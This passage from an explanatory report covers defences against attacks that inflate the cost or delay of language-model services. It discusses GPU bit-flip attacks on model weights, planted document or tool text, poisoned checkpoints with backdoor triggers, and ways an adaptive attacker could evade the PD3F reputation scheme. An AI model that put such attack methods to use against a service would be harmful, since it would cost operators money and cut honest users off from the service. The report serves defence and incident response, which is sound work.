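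Error correction should stop the bit flips that Yan and colleagues describe for BitHydra, if each flip falls in a different block. An attacker would need at least three flips in one block to alter a weight without being detected. Lin, Qu and colleagues tested four cards with error correction off and found about 190,000 flips, but only two blocks with three flips, both on the A5000.

If two bits flip in the same block, the GPU detects the error, stops its work and stays unusable until someone resets it. On an A6000 with error correction on, this happened about once an hour during an attack, and recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes. An attacker who resumed after each reset could keep the card out of service for up to a quarter of the time. This wouldn't increase the token bill, but it would be a simpler way to harm availability than making answers longer. Newer data-centre cards can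 confine such an error to the program that caused it.

Corrupted data remains usable for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stops. That is too little time to lengthen a model's answer, but Lin, Qu and colleagues used it to take control of a computer whose IOMMU was off. They also took control with the IOMMU on by using an error that the hardware didn't detect.

Lin, Qu and colleagues report that Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer, but argue from their results that it isn't enough. They told Nvidia and three large cloud providers in April 2026, and Nvidia planned to publish a security notice on 25 August. Operators should still turn error correction on, because it corrects single bit flips and detects double ones. It uses 6.25% of the memory on these cards and slows them by up to 10%. Some cards don't have error correction, and the cloud provider the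 researchers used didn't let customers turn it on.

Administrators can also watch the GPU's count of corrected errors, because a sudden rise may reveal an attack. But the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and doesn't show the ones that the hardware corrects wrongly.

### Comparing the protections

In these papers, only the GPUThor tests of error correction measure how well any of the following protections works against altered weights, so the comparison is based mostly on each protection's mechanism.

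| Protection | What it catches or prevents | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Repairs one flip in a block and detects two | Three or more flips in a block, and weights that an intruder rewrites | 6.25% of memory and up to 10% of speed on the cards tested |
| Periodic checksums of the weights in memory | Any change since the last check | Harm between checks | One read of all the weights per check |
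| Tenant isolation | Attacks from other customers' programs | Malicious code in the operator's own software | Spare capacity that nobody else can use |
| Redundant storage of critical weights | Changes to the weights that have copies | Changes anywhere else | A few kilobytes to a few megabytes |
| Reloading from trusted storage | Removes any change to the weights | A new attack after the reload | The time to load the model |

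A periodic checksum has to cover the copy of the weights that the GPU is using, because the file on disk may still be correct after that copy is corrupted. The check should take little GPU time. A dense model already reads nearly all its weights at each decoding step, so one check needs about as much memory traffic as one step. Steps took about 35 milliseconds in one of the earlier tests on a shared server. Even if a check took ten times as long, running it every minute would use about 0.6% of the GPU's time. For a mixture-of-experts model, a check would need more memory traffic than a step, because each step reads only some of the experts. Yan and colleagues warn that detection methods often add substantial overhead on language models, so an operator should measure the check's overhead.

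Frequent checks limit the loss from altered weights. The example service that returns 100,000 answers a month handles about 140 an hour. If altered weights lengthen each answer from 400 to 8,000 tokens, at $20 per million tokens the tampering adds about $21 if it is caught within an hour and $15,200 if it goes undetected for a month. A busier service needs more frequent checks. The reference checksum must be stored on another machine, or an intruder who rewrites the weights could replace it too.

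Checksums also catch changes that don't affect the length of answers. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses bit flips to make a language model less accurate while its text still reads naturally. An alarm based on output length would probably miss such an attack.

Redundant storage is a suitable defense against BitHydra because the attack changes so little of the model. The end token's row takes up 4 kilobytes if it has 4,096 weights of one byte each. The server could keep three copies of it in different parts of memory and use the value that at least two copies share. Mixtral's routers are also small, with about a million weights, or 2 megabytes at two bytes each, in a model of about 93 gigabytes. Protecting both the row and the routers would force an attacker to find other weights that affect stopping. The adapted attack that flipped bits anywhere in Samantha suggests that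 such weights exist, at least in some models.

Both papers assume an attacker who shares hardware with the model, and isolation removes that sharing. It has to cover the whole physical server, because a customer with a separate GPU may still share main memory with the cached weights. The operator should also turn on the IOMMU, although GPUBreach shows that this isn't always enough. For a service on shared workstation cards with GDDR6, moving the model to machines that run no outside code is probably the most useful change.

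If a check finds altered weights, the server needs a clean copy from storage that the attacker can't change. The operator must either clear the page cache before reloading the model or load it on another machine, and then check the weights in memory again. Using another machine is safer because the attacker may still be running code on the first one.

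## Setting limits, telling the causes apart and recovering

Loading clean weights ends an attack only if altered weights caused it, and an operator may need days to identify the cause. Costs keep rising in the meantime, so operators should set hard limits first, then monitor, diagnose and recover.

An output limit works even when the cause is unknown, because the serving software enforces it however an attack is delivered. The limit also caps computation directly, since each generated token takes one step.

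A limit restricts only the stage it applies to. In a test of TrackShield described by Gu and colleagues, tracking took 10.94 seconds under attack, and 10.85 of those were spent comparing the appearance of detected objects, a step that runs before TrackShield's caps apply. Limits also harm some honest users, who get truncated answers or refusals.

### Setting an output limit from ordinary answers

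Suppose a service returns 100,000 answers a month with a mean length of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 300. The figures below assume that the lengths follow a lognormal distribution, in which most answers are short and a few are very long.

| Limit set at | Tokens | Ordinary answers cut off each month | Highest amplification factor | Highest bill at $20 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
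| 95th percentile | 960 | 5,000 | 2.4 | $1,920 |
| 99th percentile | 1,510 | 1,000 | 3.8 | $3,020 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2,520 | 100 | 6.3 | $5,040 |
| A round 8,000 tokens | 8,000 | Almost none | 20 | $16,000 |

Moving the limit from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile reduces the share of ordinary answers cut off from 5% to 0.1%, but raises the highest possible bill 2.6-fold. This is worthwhile for most services, because truncation hurts customers every month, while a service would face the highest bill only if an attack affected every answer.

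Estimating the 99.9th percentile takes a lot of clean data, because only about ten answers in a log of 10,000 lie above it. If an attack produced just 0.1% of the logged answers and they all ran to the old limit, the estimate could end up close to that limit. If the old limit was too low, it also cut some answers short and their full lengths weren't recorded, so the operator should collect the lengths under a generous limit.

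Each type of task needs its own limit, because a 2,520-token limit would let a five-token label grow to 504 times its length. Reasoning models also need a separate limit on reasoning tokens.

A customer who gets a truncated answer still pays for it and may send the question again. The application can read the stop code, tell the user that the answer is incomplete and offer to continue. Each continuation must count towards the user's allowance, or an attacker could keep asking for the next part.

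### Limits per reply, task, user, day and account

| Limit on | What it contains | What gets past it | Honest users it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | One endless answer | Many replies, each just under the limit | People who need long answers |
| Task | An agent that keeps making calls | Many separate tasks | People with complicated jobs |
| User | One person who uses too much | One attacker with many identities | Heavy users |
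| Day | The loss before someone looks into it | An attack that resumes every day | Everyone, on a busy day |
| Account with the provider | The total for the month | Nothing beyond a small overrun | Everyone, until the limit resets |

If output tokens cost $20 per million, a limit of 50,000 per user per day caps the operator's cost at $1 per user per day. An attacker with 250 identities can still cost the operator $250 a day. A limit on total usage prevents this, but in the GateDrain tests such a cap turned away about half of the requests from honest anonymous users.

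An operator can make new identities less useful by giving them a small allowance that grows. If a new user gets 5,000 tokens on the first day, the same 250 identities cost $25. Model providers do something similar with their own customers. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, new organisations may start with limits below the standard ones, and their limits rise as they build up a usage history. Google asks Gemini API customers to prepay for its paid tiers and bases access to the higher ones on total spending and account age.

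A spending limit on the whole account turns a cost attack into an outage. Suppose a shop's chatbot normally costs $800 a month and the shop sets a hard monthly limit of $1,600. A hostile visitor who gets 10,000 answers of 8,000 tokens on the first of the month uses up the limit, and the chatbot stays down until the next month. With a daily limit of $53, about 330 such answers shut it down, but only until the next day. The daily limit is easier to reach and may shut the chatbot down during a sale, but one burst of hostile requests does much less damage.

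With an output limit of 2,520 tokens, the attacker would need about 32,000 answers to use up the same $1,600. The shop can also give anonymous visitors and logged-in customers separate budgets, so that using up one group's budget doesn't close the service to the other group. When 80% of a budget is gone, the application can shorten answers or ask visitors to log in before it has to refuse requests.

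### PD3F and the claim of 500% more capacity

In *PD3F*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to make limits fall mainly on attackers. Their system scores each user's past requests, then uses the score to decide whose requests go first and how long the answers may be. Several of the researchers also built the AutoDoS attack.

After each request, the server compares its running time T, peak GPU use G and output length L with the averages for ordinary requests:

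I = ‖(T, G, L)‖ / ‖(average T, average G, average L)‖

The formula, as printed, combines seconds, percentages and tokens without rescaling them, so the token count dominates. If an ordinary request takes 7 seconds and 250 tokens, an attack takes 115 seconds and 4,096 tokens, and both use 90% of the GPU, I is 15.4, close to the ratio of the token counts alone, 16.4. A second index measures how closely a request's time, memory use and input and output lengths resemble the ordinary pattern.

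Each user has a queue and a reputation score, S, and the server takes requests from the users with the highest scores. If both indices are normal, the score rises by γ/I, where γ is a constant. If only one is normal, the score falls by γ, and if both exceed their thresholds, it falls by γ × I. Users who have waited a long time regain some of their score.

The score also sets a soft limit on the length of the user's answers:

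soft limit = L_min + (S / S₀) × (L_max − L_min)

Here S₀ is the score of a new user, L_max is the output limit and L_min is twice the average length of an ordinary answer. If L_min is 500 and L_max is 4,096, a user with half the starting score gets about 2,300 tokens. Past that point, the server raises the end token's logit, which makes the answer likely to end soon. This doesn't guarantee that it will stop, so the service still needs the hard limit.

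The claimed gain of up to 500% in access capacity for honest users comes from tests with AutoDoS and is relative to a server that takes requests in order of arrival. Relative to a server that gives each user a turn, the gain is about 200%. The figure in the paper's conclusion is only "over 50%". Gu and colleagues cite the 500% figure without stating the baseline.

The test also favours the defence because the server handled one request at a time, a setting Zhang and colleagues chose to make the defence as effective as possible. Each long answer then blocks all other requests until it ends, so the gain would probably be much smaller on a server that batches requests.

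Early termination seems to contribute a lot, since processing all the requests without it took 1.3 to 3.6 times as long on the two models tested. Serving users in turn instead of by reputation reduced honest users' throughput by 25% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare PD3F with a lower fixed output limit. A limit of 1,000 tokens would have shortened a 4,096-token attack by about three-quarters without computing any scores, so an operator should try that first.

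Without an attack, Llama-70B completed 40% fewer requests a minute with PD3F (0.38) than when it served them in order of arrival (0.63). The other five models completed between 5% fewer and 24% more with PD3F. These differences may be partly chance. The order of requests shouldn't change the total time when a server handles them one by one, yet the same 50 requests took Llama-8B 413 seconds in order of arrival and 313 seconds when users took turns.

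Zhang and colleagues report that PD3F identified attacks with over 99% accuracy, but their ordinary requests came from sets of test questions with fairly short answers and, as they note, included no requests for long texts. The results therefore don't show that PD3F can tell an attacker from a customer who wants a long report.

They didn't test an attacker who adapts to the system either. The attacker could open a new account for each request, because new users start with a full score and the server can assess a request only after it has finished. The attacker could also raise a lowered score by sending small requests. Under the formulas, two requests with an I of 0.2 restore the score lost to an attack with an I of 10, provided requests that small count as normal under the thresholds.

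Gu and colleagues write that none of the defences they reviewed had been tested against an adaptive latency attacker. The twelve image filters in the GateDrain tests appear to be an exception, and all twelve failed. A hard limit depends less on such tests, because an attacker who knows the limit still can't exceed it. The tester should instead check how much damage many requests just below the limit can do together.

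### What providers offer in late 2026

A "limit" on a billing page may stop requests or only send an email. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which lets traffic continue, from a hard limit, which makes requests fail. Anthropic's limits stop requests, as do those in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and Mistral's *Usage limits*. For Bedrock, Amazon's service for running hosted models, AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* warns that alerts alone do not stop spending. To stop it, the customer has to connect the budget to a small program that withdraws access.

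| Provider | What stops requests | What the limit covers | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A hard limit | An organisation or a project, by the month | Whether someone has switched on enforcement, which is a separate setting |
| Anthropic | The cap for the customer's tier, or a lower limit the customer sets | An organisation or a workspace, by the month | Usage that a limit on the default workspace may miss, such as managed agent sessions |
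| Google Cloud | A spend cap | One service in one project, by the month | Whether the budget is a spend cap or sends alerts only |
| Amazon Bedrock | A program the customer builds | Whatever the budget tracks | Whether the program works, and how late its cost data arrive |
| Mistral | A workspace limit | A workspace, by the month | Which applications share the workspace |

Spending can exceed a hard limit. OpenAI expects a slight excess, and Google Cloud lets running requests finish and bills for them. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives a delay of about ten minutes for caps set in AI Studio. The overrun is the rate of spending multiplied by the delay, so an attack that costs $8 a minute would add about $80.

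A rate limit doesn't protect a monthly budget. The lowest output limit that Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5.5 is 400,000 tokens a minute. At $20 per million tokens, output at that rate costs $8 a minute, enough to reach the lowest tier's $500 monthly cap in about an hour. Customers on Anthropic's Custom tier have no standard monthly cap.

Per-person spending limits mostly cover an organisation's own staff. Anthropic's *Spend Limits API* sets them for members of a Claude Enterprise account, and in OpenAI workspaces a user's limit and the workspace cap apply independently. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* says Bedrock has no built-in spending cap per user, and describes a workaround that lags by about an hour if it relies on billing data. A shop with a public chatbot has to count each visitor's tokens itself.

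The spending controls that providers offer can change within a year. Baker (2026) reports in a software vendor's blog post, *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, that OpenAI removed hard limits from its API earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. Users in the forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* noticed the removal. Baker also reports that AWS added cost controls for individual agent runs on 6 August. Later that month, AWS (2026) extended its detection of unusual spending to other companies' models on Bedrock, but this service only sends alerts.

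An operator can test a spending limit by setting it to a few dollars on a test project and sending requests until they fail. The operator should record how far spending exceeds the limit and what error users see, and check that the application stops retrying. Anthropic warns that automatic retries keep failing after a customer reaches their tier's cap.

### Finding the cause with a replay

With limits in place, the operator can watch for changes that stay below them. Useful daily figures are the number of requests, the average answer length, the share of answers at the limit and the time per token, each broken down by task and server. If the number of requests rises sharply but answer length stays normal, the likely causes are a stolen key, an agent in a loop or new customers. If answers have become longer, the next step is a replay.

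A replay sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts directly to each server, with the usual settings but without live documents, tools or cached answers. The operator records the normal result when the service is known to be healthy. If the lengths have a mean of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 300, the standard error of the mean for n prompts is

300 / √n

With 100 prompts, the standard error is 30 tokens, so an alarm set three standard errors above the baseline of 400 tokens goes off at 490. With 400 prompts, the standard error falls to 15 tokens and the alarm goes off at 445. The larger set is better for detecting small changes, because an alarm at 490 catches a true rise to 490 only about half the time.

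These thresholds are looser than necessary because much of the standard deviation comes from differences between prompts, and every run uses the same prompts. The operator can set a tighter threshold by running the whole set several times on a healthy server and measuring how much the mean varies. If answers to the same prompt vary by only 100 tokens, the alarm threshold for a set of 100 prompts is 430.

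Replaying 100 prompts costs about $0.80 in output tokens at $20 per million. Doing this every hour on ten servers would cost $5,760 a month, seven times the example service's normal bill. Doing it once a day would cost $240 a month and produce about one false alarm every two and a half months. The operator should also replay the prompts after every update and whenever live answers get longer.

If a few live requests are long but the replay is normal, the operator should suspect the inputs or the documents that came with them. The operator then reruns the long requests without the documents and, if they are still long, runs them on a trusted model. A request that is long only on the deployed model may contain the trigger for a backdoor, which a replay of ordinary prompts can't rule out.

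If the replay gets longer on one server, the operator first compares the weights in that server's memory with a clean copy, then compares its software and settings with those of the other servers. Model copies that share a physical machine may all have loaded the same corrupted file from its page cache, so the operator should group the results by machine.

If the replay lengthens on every server, the likely cause is the checkpoint, a software update or the settings. The operator restores the previous version of each, one at a time, on a spare server and repeats the replay after each change. An innocent mistake can look like an attack, such as a new prompt template that leaves out the marker for where the model's answer should end.

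A customer of a hosted model can't choose which server handles a request. Replaying requests several times may show that only some answers have become longer, but only the provider can trace those answers to a machine, so the customer should send the provider the request identifiers and times.

### Recovering from each cause

Restarting a server can destroy the only copy of its altered weights, so the operator should first redirect the server's traffic and copy its memory while it is still running. Comparing that copy with the clean file shows which bits changed. A change in the end token's row fits an attack like BitHydra, while a single changed bit elsewhere may be an ordinary memory fault.

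| Cause | First step | Repair | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted prompts | Lower the account's limits or suspend it | Replace the key if someone stole it | Prompts, answers, stop codes and account records |
| Planted document or tool text | Remove the document or switch off the tool | Clear caches and agents' saved histories, and restrict who can edit the source | The exact text, its version and its source |
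| Overloaded shared server | Limit new requests and cancel those whose users have left | Change the memory quotas or use fair scheduling | Queue lengths, cache use and preemptions |
| Altered weights | Take the server out of service without restarting it | Load clean weights on another machine and check them in memory | The altered weights and the memory error counts |
| Poisoned checkpoint | Return every server to the last accepted version | Retrain without the bad examples and repeat the acceptance test | The checkpoint, the training data and the supplier's records |
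| Update or settings | Restore the previous version | Correct the fault and replay before release | Both versions and the record of changes |

The evidence often includes customers' private text, so only the investigators should have access to it. After the repair, the operator runs the replay again and restores traffic in stages.

Restoring service after a spending limit has cut it off can leave it without that protection. On Google Cloud, a cap that someone has lifted by hand doesn't trigger again that month unless they also raise its amount, so they should do that straight away. Services can take up to an hour to recover fully. On OpenAI's API, the error code shows whether requests failed because of the project's limit, the organisation's limit or an empty credit balance, and each needs a different fix.

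Refunds depend on who paid for the extra computation. If a provider's altered weights lengthened its customers' answers, it can work out each refund as

price per token × (tokens billed − tokens expected)

A customer who received 1,000 answers of 8,000 tokens instead of 400 paid $160 instead of $8 and should get back $152. The refund should be calculated from the answer length expected from that customer's own earlier requests. If their answers averaged 2,000 tokens, the refund is $120. Subscribers should get back the allowance that the long answers used up, and customers may have a separate claim for delays.

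An application operator whose visitors sent crafted prompts has a weaker case for a credit, because the model provider did the work that the application requested. Google holds customers responsible for spending before a cap takes effect. The operator can still ask for a credit and supply the logs, but shouldn't count on getting one.

### A checklist for the reviewer

A reviewer should ask for the evidence in the right-hand column rather than accept a description of the setting. If the service fails any of the first five checks, its costs may have no reliable upper bound, however good its monitoring is.

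| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the server enforce an output limit that includes reasoning tokens? | A test request that stops at the limit |
| Does one budget cover a whole task, including retries, tools and delegated work? | A test agent in a loop that stops on time |
| Does a total limit hold when many accounts act together? | A load test with many accounts, including the share of honest users refused |
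| Does the spending limit stop requests? | The overrun and error message from a test project |
| Has someone accepted the highest possible cost per hour, day and month? | The calculation in dollars, with a name and a date |
| Do the limits suit ordinary users? | Clean length data for each task, and a count of truncated answers |
| Has the team measured each expensive stage under attack? | Completed test reports with baselines and failed attempts |
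| Did someone who knew the defences try to get past them? | The attempts and their results |
| Do the running weights match the version that passed its acceptance test? | Checksums of the weights in memory, and the error-correction settings |
| Can the team tell a bad input from a bad server or checkpoint? | A recent replay for each server, with its alarm threshold |
| Do the logs identify the account, document versions, server, model version and stop code? | One expensive request traced from start to finish |
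| Has the team practised recovery? | The date of the last drill, the time to restore clean service, the evidence saved and the refund rule |
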